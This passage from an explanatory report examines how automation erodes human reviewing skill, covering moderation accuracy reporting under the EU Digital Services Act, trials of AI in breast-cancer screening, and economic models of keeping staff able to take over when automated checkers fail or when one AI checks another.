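The companies can audit their filters if they keep enough competent people to judge a random sample. Facebook's missing estimates in 2020 show how quickly this becomes impossible without reviewers. In 2026, TikTok planned to move quality assurance from Dublin to other regional hubs (Irish Examiner's *Loss of up to 300 Irish jobs at TikTok*), and it had already made 11 content quality analysts in London redundant. All 11 belonged to a union, and four former workers claim they lost their jobs for this reason, according to Workplace Journal (2026). Insiders at Meta complained that the company had too few measures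 of its AI's performance, which Meta denies.

Outsiders depend largely on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, for information about moderation. It requires large platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language and how accurate their automated systems are. The 2024 report showed that TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish, and that it had cut the number of English, French and German moderators while adding staff not assigned to a language.

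The accuracy figures are harder to use because TikTok's reports probably count different things. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives an accuracy rate of 99.2 percent for the first half of 2025, when the company removed 27.8 million pieces of content in the EU. For the second half, TikTok reported about 112 million removals, 93.8 percent of them automated, and said 97.6 percent of automated decisions proved correct (Social Media Today). Removals are unlikely to have quadrupled in six months, so accuracy may not have fallen.

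If the 97.6 percent accuracy rate applies to removals, filters still wrongly took down about 2.5 million items in the EU in half a year. The figure also doesn't count the harmful posts that filters left up. A filter that removed only the most blatant violations could be almost perfectly accurate by this measure and still miss most harmful posts.

Independent researchers could help fill that gap by sampling posts that are still online. But the European Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Better access would let researchers estimate how much the filters miss, but to check for wrongful removals they would also need the removed posts, which are no longer public.

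## What has AI changed for radiologists who double-read scans?

Radiologists in European breast screening were checking one another's work decades before they had useful AI. Most programmes use double reading, in which two readers judge each scan independently and a further review settles disagreements. German readers examine hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

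The second reader was therefore already a checker, but of another person's work. This reader usually does the whole reading again without knowing what the first reader decided, unlike an approver. If AI takes over one of the readings, radiologists lose both practice at reading and a check on their colleagues. In the Swedish region of Skåne, however, the second reader can see the first reader's verdict, which makes the job closer to approving.

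Two readers find more cancers than one. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of 257,671 Danish mammograms, found that the first reader alone detected 63.7 percent of cancers, while both readers together detected 73.9 percent. But double reading takes nearly twice as much work as single reading, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

### The software of the 2000s

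American radiologists tried software as a cheaper second opinion. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection, which marked suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, began paying more for its use in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

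The large studies came after the software had spread. Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared 43 American facilities, seven of which had introduced the software. At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent and biopsies rose by about a fifth, but radiologists did not clearly find more cancers. Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) examined more than 600,000 digital mammograms and found no improvement in accuracy with the software. Radiologists who worked both with and without it detected a smaller share of cancers when they used it, perhaps because an unmarked image reassured them.

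The old software produced many false marks, and its designers had to specify which features it should look for. Newer systems learn those features from large collections of images. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) calls them a qualitatively different generation. Even so, experience with the old software is a good reason to judge AI by what happens when radiologists use it, not by its accuracy on stored images.

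### Four places for AI

A screening programme can use AI in several ways, which leave very different amounts of work for people:

| Role of the AI | What people still do |
|---|---|
| Triage: it scores each scan for risk | One person reads most scans, and two read the riskiest |
| Second reader: it replaces one of the two people | One person reads every scan, and people review any that either reader flags |
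| Third reader: it reads alongside two people | Two people read every scan, and people also review the AI's extra flags |
| Sole reader: it reads every scan alone | People see only the scans that the AI flags |

Radiologists become full exception handlers only when AI is the sole reader. When AI triages scans or acts as a second reader, a person still examines every image, so radiologists' jobs have changed less than those of translators who now correct machine drafts.

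### The MASAI trial

The most thorough test of triage has been the large Swedish trial mentioned earlier, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). Between April 2021 and December 2022, its organisers randomly assigned women at four screening sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on those scoring 8 or above. One radiologist read examinations scoring up to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which made up 7.2 percent of the total.

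| | Reading with AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

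*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 105,915 women and is the source for the first four rows. With AI support, radiologists did 44 percent less reading and found 29 percent more cancers. The last two rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

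The trial's main measure was cancers that appear between screenings, because they tend to be more dangerous and include those that readers missed. The fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 could easily be chance. The organisers wanted to rule out a rise of more than 20 percent and narrowly succeeded, since the confidence interval runs from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise.

Both groups correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer, so the radiologists with AI did not find more cancers just by recalling more women. Sensitivity, in the earlier sense of *d′*, was about 2.8 without AI and 3.0 with it.

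MASAI leaves some questions open. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, and all worked at one centre with one AI product. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of these might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

It also didn't time the readers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a report on the first 80,000 women, estimated that AI had saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work, assuming 50 examinations an hour. Their breakdown by risk score shows how unevenly the cancers were spread:

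| AI risk score | Examinations | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

A radiologist reading the examinations with the lowest scores, at 50 an hour, would find about one cancer every 100 hours, or one in 5,000 examinations. Cancer was much more common in the experiment by Evans and colleagues, where American radiologists missed 30 percent of cancers when 1 percent of examinations showed one. The radiologists reading the low-scoring examinations could also see the scores, which gave them reason not to expect cancer.

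Lång and colleagues intended this, reasoning that readers would recall fewer healthy women if they knew cancer was unlikely and miss fewer cancers if they knew it was likely. The overall results suggest that the trade was worthwhile. But they don't show what share of the cancers in the low-risk group the radiologists caught, which an employer would need to know before deciding whether to keep paying for those readings.

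### Replacing a reader or adding one

ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital, tested the other three roles at once. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing the others' verdicts. If any of them flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it, this time with the AI's findings in front of them, and decided whether to recall the woman. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, could then work out what each combination of readers would have found:

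| Initial readers | Scans sent for discussion | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist with AI found slightly more cancers than two radiologists. AI alone found almost as many as the pair and would have led to 47 percent fewer recalls. Only the initial reading would have been done by AI alone, since radiologists still discussed every scan it flagged, but no doctor would have looked at the other 94 percent. All three readers read every woman's scans, so we can't tell from the study how many cancers would have appeared between screenings under each arrangement.

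Adding AI to two radiologists finds the most cancers but creates more work. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues tested this with 15,356 women in Germany (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, 2026). The AI raised the number of cancers found from 105 to 115 and the number of cases for discussion from 1,403 to 2,264. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that usually grows slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, and four of those were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The AI and the radiologists missed different cancers, but the numbers are too small to show that AI is worse at finding aggressive ones.

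The GEMINI study in Aberdeen limited the extra work by having other readers review only the scans that the AI flagged but the original readers had cleared. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, followed 10,889 women, all of whom had ordinary double reading. The additional readers reviewed 1,345 scans, most of them in under 30 seconds, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers.

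GEMINI's estimate of the work saved is less reliable. De Vries and colleagues used the AI's results to simulate a programme in which the AI also replaced the second reader whenever the first reader and the AI both classed a scan as clear. They calculated that this could cut reading by up to 31 percent. But a simulation can't show whether people would read differently if they knew no colleague would read after them. Some of the researchers also worked for the companies behind the AI.

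In the Capital Region of Denmark, AI went into routine use in late 2021. One experienced radiologist reads the scans that the AI scores as low-risk, and two read the rest with its help. Andreas Lauritzen and colleagues (2024) compared roughly 60,000 women screened in the year before the change with 58,000 screened in the year after. The number of cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women, while recalls fell by about a fifth and the radiologists' reading workload fell by about a third.

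As in the Polish colonoscopy study, other things may have changed between the two periods. Ciurescu and colleagues point out that non-randomised studies report larger and more precise gains, as one would expect if other changes were inflating them. Still, the Danish figures and MASAI show changes in the same direction.

### Do radiologists make good use of AI's advice?

The screening results look much better than those of an experiment on chest X-rays. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues asked 180 radiologists to estimate the probability of various diseases, sometimes with an AI system's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but on average their diagnoses improved only when they had the clinical history, not when they had the AI's predictions.

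Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own impression, and wrongly treated the two as independent evidence although both came largely from the same image. Confident predictions helped, but uncertain ones did harm.

This is compatible with the mammography experiments described earlier, in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions, because a radiologist can undervalue good advice on most cases and still follow bad advice on others. Both kinds of experiment suggest that people are poor at telling when the machine is right. Sánchez describes a similar result outside radiology. Doctors who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic cases and those who couldn't scored 74 percent, while the model alone scored 92 percent.

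Radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD seem to have shown the same reluctance. The trial's published totals imply that the AI alone flagged 1,898 scans and that, after discussion, radiologists recalled only 87 of these women, or 4.6 percent. They recalled 40 percent of the women flagged by at least one radiologist. Yet cancer was found in 22 percent of the recalled women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 15 percent of those a radiologist had flagged. Some caution made sense, because two radiologists had already seen nothing wrong. But the higher yield suggests that they recalled too few of the women flagged only by the AI, and may have dismissed some cancers. Dembrower's team later concluded that radiologists relied less on flags from AI than on flags from each other, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*.

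If people combine their judgment with a machine's so badly, it may be better to give each case to one or the other. Agarwal and colleagues recommended this unless someone could correct the radiologists' mistakes. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on stored British mammograms, using software that learned when to accept the AI's reading and when to rely on the doctors'. Compared with double reading, it cut false alarms by 25 percent without missing more cancers, and reduced the doctors' work by 66 percent. In a later experiment on fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the rest to people. Showing people the AI's prediction on those cases added almost no benefit.

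Unlike these two tests, MASAI took place in working clinics. It used a compromise in which the AI decided how many people should read a scan but never cleared one by itself. Radiologists with AI clearly did better than radiologists without it. This may be because those with AI examined each scan before seeing its marks. They may also have improved with practice. The gain in detection was 20 percent among the first 80,000 women and 29 percent in the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had become used to the AI and trusted it more.

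### Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Hinton was nearly right about the narrow task of reading mammograms. In ScreenTrustCAD, which began five years after his prediction, AI roughly matched two experienced radiologists. But he was wrong about the demand for radiologists. In 2025 American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015, according to an essay by Deena Mousa in the magazine *Works in Progress*. Vacancy rates were at record highs. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated that the United Kingdom had 29 percent fewer radiologists than it needed in 2024, and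 expected the gap to reach 39 percent by 2029. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

Reading images is a small part of some radiologists' work. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026), Hovda, Holen and Hofvind counted the hours at all 16 Norwegian breast centres. Reading screening mammograms took 6.5 of the 70.7 full-time positions, or 9 percent. The radiologists spent the rest of their time on tasks such as discussing doubtful cases, examining recalled women and diagnosing patients with symptoms. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would therefore save only 4.5 percent of their work.

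A higher recall rate could cancel out that saving. Hovda and colleagues assume that a radiologist spends a minute on each reading and an hour on each recalled woman. If AI raised the recall rate from 3.2 to 5.5 percent, the extra examinations would take 4.6 positions, more than the 3.3 that AI had saved. Recalls didn't rise that much in the Swedish studies, but a badly adjusted system could leave radiologists with more work.

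Demand has also grown. In Britain, the number of CT and MRI scans rose by about 8 percent in 2024, while the number of radiologists rose by less than 5 percent. Several guidelines now recommend mammography for women in their forties and early seventies as well as those in their fifties and sixties. When AI takes over a radiologist's scan reading, an employer with a long queue of patients has plenty of other work for that radiologist, whereas a translation agency may need fewer translators. Radiologists' position could change if AI learned to do more of their job or if the queues disappeared.

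### Can AI read without a doctor?

In a few cases, regulators have allowed AI to read medical images without a specialist. In 2018 the FDA authorised a system that checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. In the trial behind that decision, which Sánchez describes, the system detected 87.2 percent of cases among 900 people and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those without the disease. In 2022 ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification to report on chest X-rays by itself when it is highly confident they are normal. A radiologist reads the others.

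Breast screening still relies on human readers. By the end of 2025 the FDA had authorised more than a thousand AI medical devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology, but nearly all of them assist a doctor. US law requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. Hovda and colleagues read the EU's AI Act as requiring human oversight of medical decisions, but they note that nobody has yet defined oversight, and that the definition might eventually allow AI to clear low-risk mammograms alone. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Italy's national guidelines now suggest using AI to choose between one human reader and two, but do not suggest using none.

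Liability is another obstacle to letting AI clear scans. A hospital would have to settle who is liable for a missed cancer, and at present it is usually the radiologist. AI can add to the radiologist's risk. In an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025), mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if they learned that AI had caught it.

There are also medical reasons for caution. Ciurescu and colleagues combined nine studies of AI reading alone and found that it detected 73.3 percent of cancers on average. Accuracy varied so much that they advise every programme to test a system locally before using it. In Aberdeen, the GEMINI researchers paused updates to the mammography machines during the study because earlier work had shown that updates could affect the AI. If no humans read the scans, staff might not notice such a problem until cancers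 began to appear between screenings.

Still, the case for human reading is weak for scans that the AI rates as very low risk. If a radiologist needs 100 hours to find one cancer among those scans, they might save more lives by spending that time in a clinic for women with symptoms.

### Has anyone measured the readers' unaided skill?

No published study seems to have followed mammogram readers over time to see whether their ability to read without AI declines. Sánchez appraised nine main studies of AI in diagnosis, and only the Polish colonoscopy study tested for a loss of unaided skill. He used his judgment to choose the studies and did not search exhaustively, so others may exist.

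MASAI offers indirect evidence on whether working with AI weakens radiologists' unaided reading. The same radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which, so they read without AI in about half of their sessions. If working with AI had quickly weakened their unaided reading, they should have found fewer cancers than usual in the group without AI. The detection rate in that group was 5.0 per 1,000, the same as the organisers had observed in the programme before the trial. This is mildly reassuring, but the trial lasted only 20 months, and reading without AI half of the time may have been enough to keep the radiologists in practice. A detection rate also depends on how many of the women have cancer.

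Britain could get a better answer from an existing test called PERFORMS, in which its screening readers regularly judge sets of mammograms with known outcomes. If they continued to take it without AI, researchers could compare readers at centres that adopt AI with readers at centres that don't.

### Fewer readings per person

Many programmes require readers to judge a minimum number of mammograms each year. Britain and Germany set the minimum at 5,000, while American radiologists need only 960 every two years. AI makes the 5,000 minimum harder to reach. Norway's 95 readers double-read 247,122 examinations in 2024, an average of about 5,200 readings each. If AI replaced one of the two readers, the average would fall to 2,600, and at most 49 of them could reach 5,000.

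A programme could respond by using fewer readers and giving each more scans. That would keep the remaining readers in practice but not the others, and a small centre might be left with a single qualified reader. The programme could also lower the minimum, which would be risky if readers need the practice.

Triage also makes the number of readings a weaker measure of how much practice a radiologist gets. Without AI, 5,000 screening mammograms would include about 25 detectable cancers. At the rates in MASAI, 5,000 from the high-risk group would include about 360, and 5,000 from the low-risk group would include one. A radiologist who read only low-risk scans could therefore meet the minimum every year and hardly ever see a cancer.

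AI may affect beginners most. Double reading lets them read ordinary scans alongside a colleague, and discussing disputed cases shows them what each reader missed. In the MASAI trial, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Since 93 percent of the scans in the AI group needed only one reader, a beginner could have helped read just the remaining 7 percent. Those scans include many cancers but are poor training in recognising the wide variety of normal breasts that make up most of the job.

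This problem hardly arose in the trial, because only one of its 16 radiologists had less than two years' experience. A permanent programme would need a steady supply of new radiologists. Trainees could read scans that an experienced colleague also reads, purely for practice, but that would use up some of the time AI had saved.

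## Who can take over when the automated system fails?

Suppose a hospital has let AI take over one of the two readings of every mammogram, and a faulty update stops the AI from working. Radiologists could go back to doing both readings, but only if the hospital still has enough of them and they can still read well unaided. Researchers have little data on how well such fallback plans work, so economists have used mathematical models.

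Four models from 2026 describe how an organisation's ability to manage without its software changes over time. Their percentages come from invented settings that show how a mechanism works, so they are not estimates for any real hospital or company.

### A better checker and weaker people

Gan and Gan consider an organisation whose staff and an automated checker look for errors in the same work, such as programmers who review code with the help of a scanning tool. Sometimes the tool is unavailable and the programmers have to manage alone. Their ability to detect a given kind of error without it is the organisation's verification capacity. It changes from one period to the next:

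*capacity next period* = *q* × *capacity now* + *new practice and training*

Here *q* is the share of capacity that survives each period if nobody practises or trains. In the main example it is 0.85, so 15 percent fades. Practice means doing by hand some work that software would do faster, and the organisation weighs that lost time against the harm from errors that get through.

The model combines the evidence from people and the checker by adding the squares of their sensitivities (d′), and each extra bit of evidence eventually helps less than the one before. By the paper's formula, bringing barely practised staff up to full practice raises detection from about 53 to 87 percent if the checker is weak. If the checker is excellent, the same improvement in staff raises detection only from 99.3 to 99.9 percent. An organisation with an excellent checker therefore has much less reason to pay for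 practice, and in the example it stops:

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with the checker | Errors caught when it first fails | After 5 periods without it | After 10 periods without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Excellent | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These failures come after the checker has worked for a long time, when staff skill is at its lowest. The staff who relied on the excellent checker then catch 21.5 percent of errors, not much more than the 12.6 percent caught by people without any specific training. They start retraining at once, and after ten periods they are only 6 percentage points behind the staff who had the weak checker. But an average outage in the example lasts about eight periods, which means much of the recovery comes late.

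Over the long run, the organisation with the excellent checker still misses fewer errors, 8.8 percent against 15.0 percent for the one with the weak checker. It does worse during outages, when it misses 41.3 percent against 23.0 percent. The checkers are down a fifth of the time, and about 94 percent of the errors missed by the organisation with the excellent checker get through then. Most office software fails far less often. If outages were rarer, the excellent checker would look even better on average, and the organisation would have even less reason to keep its staff in practice.

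A better checker doesn't always make human skill less valuable, because some tools produce results that only an expert can interpret. Even in this model, a better checker can make skill more valuable if reviewers are allowed to wrongly reject very few correct items and they catch fewer than half of the errors.

### Retraining after the failure

An employer might plan to retrain people once the checker fails. Gan and Gan work out how much skill that employer would need to have in reserve. Suppose that catching enough errors takes a capacity of 1, that 10 percent fades each period, and that training started on the day of the failure begins to count four periods later. Staff who start with exactly 1 fall to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729 before the training helps. To have 1 left at the last of those points, they must start with:

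1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

The employer therefore needs to start with 37 percent more capacity than the work requires. This reserve grows quickly with the training delay. If training took twelve periods to add capacity, the employer would need to start with about 3.2 times what the work requires. The loss rate and the delays are again invented.

The calculation leaves out any skill that people regain during the outage. In many offices, that probably makes it too pessimistic, because people who suddenly have to do everything by hand get a lot of practice. An employer can also keep a smaller reserve if trainees are about to finish their courses or the outage is likely to be short, but it needs a larger one if experienced people are leaving.

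Some employers need no reserve because they can wait. A newspaper whose summary software breaks down can publish its articles without summaries for a week. A breast-screening programme can postpone appointments for a while, but a long delay could lead to deaths. Reviewers can also become stricter during an outage. In the example with the excellent checker, letting them wrongly reject 20 percent of correct items instead of 5 percent raises the share of errors they catch at the start from 21.5 to 50.6 percent, but it also holds up four times as many correct items.

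### Whom does a firm keep in practice?

Singh and colleagues leave out any benefit a person brings while the AI is working. In their model, the AI does the task better than the worker, so involving the worker lowers output. A firm with a captive workforce still involves the worker if it expects to need them when the AI fails.

In the model, AI can improve in capability (how good its output is when it works) or reliability (how often it works). If the AI writes better code, an engineer is just as useful as before on the days it fails. But if it fails on 2 days a year instead of 20, the firm needs the engineer's unaided skill much less. So a firm whose workers can't leave invests less in their skill if it expects AI to become more reliable, but expected gains in capability don't change its investment.

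Greater reliability also makes skill harder to keep. The model assumes that people learn by working with an AI that mostly functions and sometimes leaves them to do the task themselves. A worker's skill holds steady if the share of the work that passes through them is:

*h* = *γ* ÷ (*φπ* + *γ*)

Here *π* is the chance that the AI fails, *γ* is the rate at which skill erodes and *φ* is the rate at which people learn. With the rates from one of the paper's examples (*γ* = 0.3 and *φ* = 0.5), the worker has to be involved in 57 percent of the work to preserve their skill if the AI fails 45 percent of the time. The share rises to 86 percent if the AI fails 10 percent of the time, and to 98 percent if it fails 1 percent of the time, even though the firm would then almost never need the skill.

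A firm with a captive workforce concentrates on involving its least skilled workers. They have the most to learn, so a given amount of involvement teaches them more, and the firm only wants them to be good enough to cope in an emergency.

If workers can change jobs, firms also compete for them by offering work that teaches them something. This appeals most to fairly skilled workers, because in the model further improvement raises their future pay more. The firm also loses less by involving them, since their work is nearly as good as the AI's. It may therefore keep its best workers in practice and neglect the weakest. In this case, a more capable AI increases workers' involvement, because they have more to learn from it. Greater reliability can increase or reduce involvement, which may be highest when the AI fails fairly often but not constantly.

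Gary Becker pointed out that firms have little reason to pay for skills that workers can take elsewhere, and competition for workers doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Singh and colleagues prove that Becker's conclusion holds in their model when workers don't much care what a job teaches them. In that case, a firm that could lose its workers invests no more in their skills than a firm whose workers can't leave, and usually less.

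In one numerical example with two identical firms, one ends up involving its workers fully and the other not at all. The second firm earns more per worker, 7.732 against 7.465 in the model's units, because it can later employ people the first has trained. Similarly, if a company pays to keep its reviewers competent, a competitor may later hire them to take over when its own automated system fails.

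### Higher output now, lower output later

Even a person who knows that AI will erode their skill may choose to use it. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model someone who decides what share *u* of a worker's tasks to hand to AI. If that share stays the same, the worker's skill gradually approaches:

*S* = *maximum skill* × (1 − *u*)

An analyst who uses AI half of the time therefore ends up with half of their potential skill. This result depends on the harsh assumption that people learn nothing while they use AI, but the customer-support agents described earlier seem to have learned from its suggestions.

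In a made-up example that follows the model's equations, a fully skilled worker hands an eighth of the work to AI, and output immediately rises by 11 percent. The gain shrinks as the worker's skill fades. After about seven years output is back where it started, and it eventually settles 1.6 percent below that. Someone who foresaw this could still reasonably choose to hand over the work, because the gains come before the losses.

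Another model also supports this result. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) model people who choose how hard to work and gain skill through effort. They find that more help from AI can lower these people's productivity in the long run. They also find that if an unreliable AI's good output improves but it fails just as often, people may cut their effort so much that they produce less on average.

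Caosun and Aral use "trap" only for cases where AI leaves the worker worse off over a whole career than having no AI. This can happen when a manager decides how much AI the worker uses. In their example, a manager who expects to stay for three years hands 26 percent of the work to AI, while a worker planning a ten-year career would hand over 14 percent. The worker's skill then settles at 75 percent of its potential instead of 86 percent, and the manager has probably moved on by the time the loss is obvious.

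A trap can also arise if the worker's skill has value outside the firm, for instance in finding another job, because the firm has no reason to count that value when it decides how much work to automate.

The outcome can also depend on a person's initial skill. If AI helps beginners much more than experts, beginners use it heavily, learn little and grow more dependent on it, while experts use it sparingly and keep improving. In one hypothetical case, everyone who starts above a third of their potential eventually reaches all of it, and everyone who starts below that level loses all skill. Two colleagues with nearly the same ability could end up at opposite extremes because one joined a year earlier.

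### Falling costs and stubborn costs

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and data grow. The cost of checking the result is much harder to reduce, and in the model it is:

*cost to verify* = *w* × *t* ÷ *S*

The cost of checking work rises with the expert's pay (*w*) and the time until anyone can see whether the work was good (*t*), and falls with the expert's experience (*S*). A programmer finds out within seconds that code won't run, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was worth backing. An experienced investor may spot a bad proposal in an afternoon. However, if experts' pay rises faster than their efficiency, hiring a more experienced one makes checking more expensive.

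The dangerous tasks are those that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm may release such work unchecked, especially if someone else would suffer most of the harm. The paper describes a risk that more work will fall into this category because two processes, the "Missing Junior Loop" and the "Codifier's Curse", weaken human oversight.

The paper uses the term "Missing Junior Loop" for the loss of the routine work through which people become experts, and Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* raises the same concern. Experience grows with time spent on routine work or simulated practice, and a fixed share of it fades each year. If that share is a tenth and people spend half their time on routine work, their experience settles at 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. If automation cuts routine work to a tenth of their time, their experience settles at 1, and checking costs five times as much at the same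 rate of pay.

In the simple version of the model, an hour of simulated practice fully replaces an hour of routine work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* nevertheless argues that simulation has a limit, because a computer that could simulate a task perfectly could also automate it. That may be true, but an imperfect simulation can still teach something. Airline pilots, for example, practise engine failures in simulators, even though airlines still need pilots to fly the planes.

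The Codifier's Curse is that experts who correct a machine's work help train their replacement, as Meta's content moderators did. Experts as a group might be better off withholding what they know, but each expert gains little by refusing, because the employer can pay another for much the same corrections.

A shortage of experts matters less if their corrections have taught software to handle everything they used to handle. The danger is greatest if the software learns the common corrections but misses the rare ones. Firms would then have too little work to support many experts but would still occasionally need one.

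### Does human skill still add anything?

The models make different assumptions about whether supervising AI maintains skill. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* counts routine work and simulated practice as sources of experience, but not checking. Gan and Gan count practice and training, and Caosun and Aral count only work done without AI. But Singh and colleagues treat careful review as one way a firm can keep a worker involved and learning. Because these are assumptions, the models show what would follow if approving work eroded skill, but they aren't evidence that it does.

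They also assume that a person can contribute something the machine can't. In Gan and Gan's model, people add independent evidence even when the checker is working. Some breast screening research fits this assumption, since the AI and the radiologists in the German study missed different cancers. But in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues combined, when the AI was better than the person at the task, adding the person usually made the results worse. If reviewers mostly make good output worse, their skill is worth keeping only for emergencies.

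Even in an emergency, a person may not be much help. When a server goes down, the work hasn't changed, and a competent person can take over some of it. But a system can also fail because the work has changed. Gan and Gan point out that people then inherit unfamiliar cases and may do much worse on them than in any test on ordinary cases. Maintaining their old skills won't help if the work is beyond what people can do.

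There may also be too few people to take over. Suppose ten reviewers each approve 200 documents a day with AI and could write 20 a day without it. When the AI fails, they can produce 200 documents a day instead of 2,000, however skilled they are. The detection rates in the table above don't reflect this problem, because they measure how many errors people catch in the work they check, not how much work they complete. An employer that plans to rely on its staff in an emergency has to decide in advance which tenth of the work matters most.

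### Would anyone notice the failure?

In Gan and Gan's outages, everyone knows from the start that the checker has stopped, but real failures can go unnoticed. Gan and Gan cite GitHub documentation showing that a program can compile successfully even when the security scanner has failed to analyse it, so a company could keep releasing code the scanner hasn't checked.

A silent failure would be much worse in their example, because nobody would start retraining. The staff who relied on the excellent checker would keep catching 21.5 percent of errors, instead of recovering to 71.5 percent after ten periods. In practice they might catch even fewer, since the model doesn't include automation bias.

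The better a system has performed, the less likely people may be to suspect it. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey in which 319 office workers described 936 times they had used generative AI. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking. This is only a correlation in self-reports, but it fits the experiments in which readers missed cancers that the software hadn't marked.

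Singh and colleagues also assume that failures are obvious. In their model the AI either works or doesn't, and the worker takes over whenever it doesn't. Robotaxis with remote assistance come close to this when the software detects that it can't handle a situation and requests help. But if it misclassifies a situation with high confidence, it sends no request, and the remote worker's skill is irrelevant. To use human skill in such cases, a company needs another way to detect failures, such as regularly testing the system on problems with known answers.

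### Can another AI do the checking?

If people are slow, expensive and out of practice, an employer might use a second AI to check the first. A made-up example shows what this could achieve. Suppose that an AI checker misses 10 of every 100 errors, and the employer can add one of three further checks:

| Second check | How it does on the 10 errors that the first checker missed | Errors that get through |
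|---|---|---|
| AI that catches 90% of errors and has unrelated blind spots | Catches 9 | 1 |
| AI that catches 90% of errors but shares many blind spots with the first | Catches 4 | 6 |
| Person who catches 60% of errors and has unrelated blind spots | Catches 6 | 4 |

The best backup is a second AI that makes different mistakes from the first. But a person who is 60 percent accurate can be more useful than a second AI that is 90 percent accurate but makes the same mistakes as the first. An employer who compares only overall accuracy would wrongly choose the second AI.

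*Some Simple Economics of AGI* assumes that shared blind spots are a severe problem when AI checks AI. Its model applies a "correlation penalty", set far above 1, which makes the AI's behaviour drift away from what people intended much faster. The paper gives reasons for the penalty, such as similar training data, but doesn't measure it, so its conclusion that AI checking creates false confidence depends on an unmeasured number.

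In the table, the second AI catches four more errors even when it shares many blind spots with the first. Adding it does harm only if the employer responds by dropping a better check or releasing riskier work. That could easily happen, since approval by two systems sounds reassuring. Blind spots are probably most alike when AI agents review their own code, as they do at many organisations in the LeadDev survey.

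People's mistakes aren't necessarily independent of the AI's either. A reviewer who has read the AI's explanation may make the same mistake for the same reason. Gan and Gan note that a human reviewer and a second model could both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

A second AI may be the best protection against an ordinary outage. A company whose usual supplier goes offline can switch to another within minutes, and a subscription costs far less than keeping a hundred people's skills up to date. If the second system is good enough, the company may need no human reserve for outages. But if the first system fails because the work is unfamiliar, the second may well fail too.

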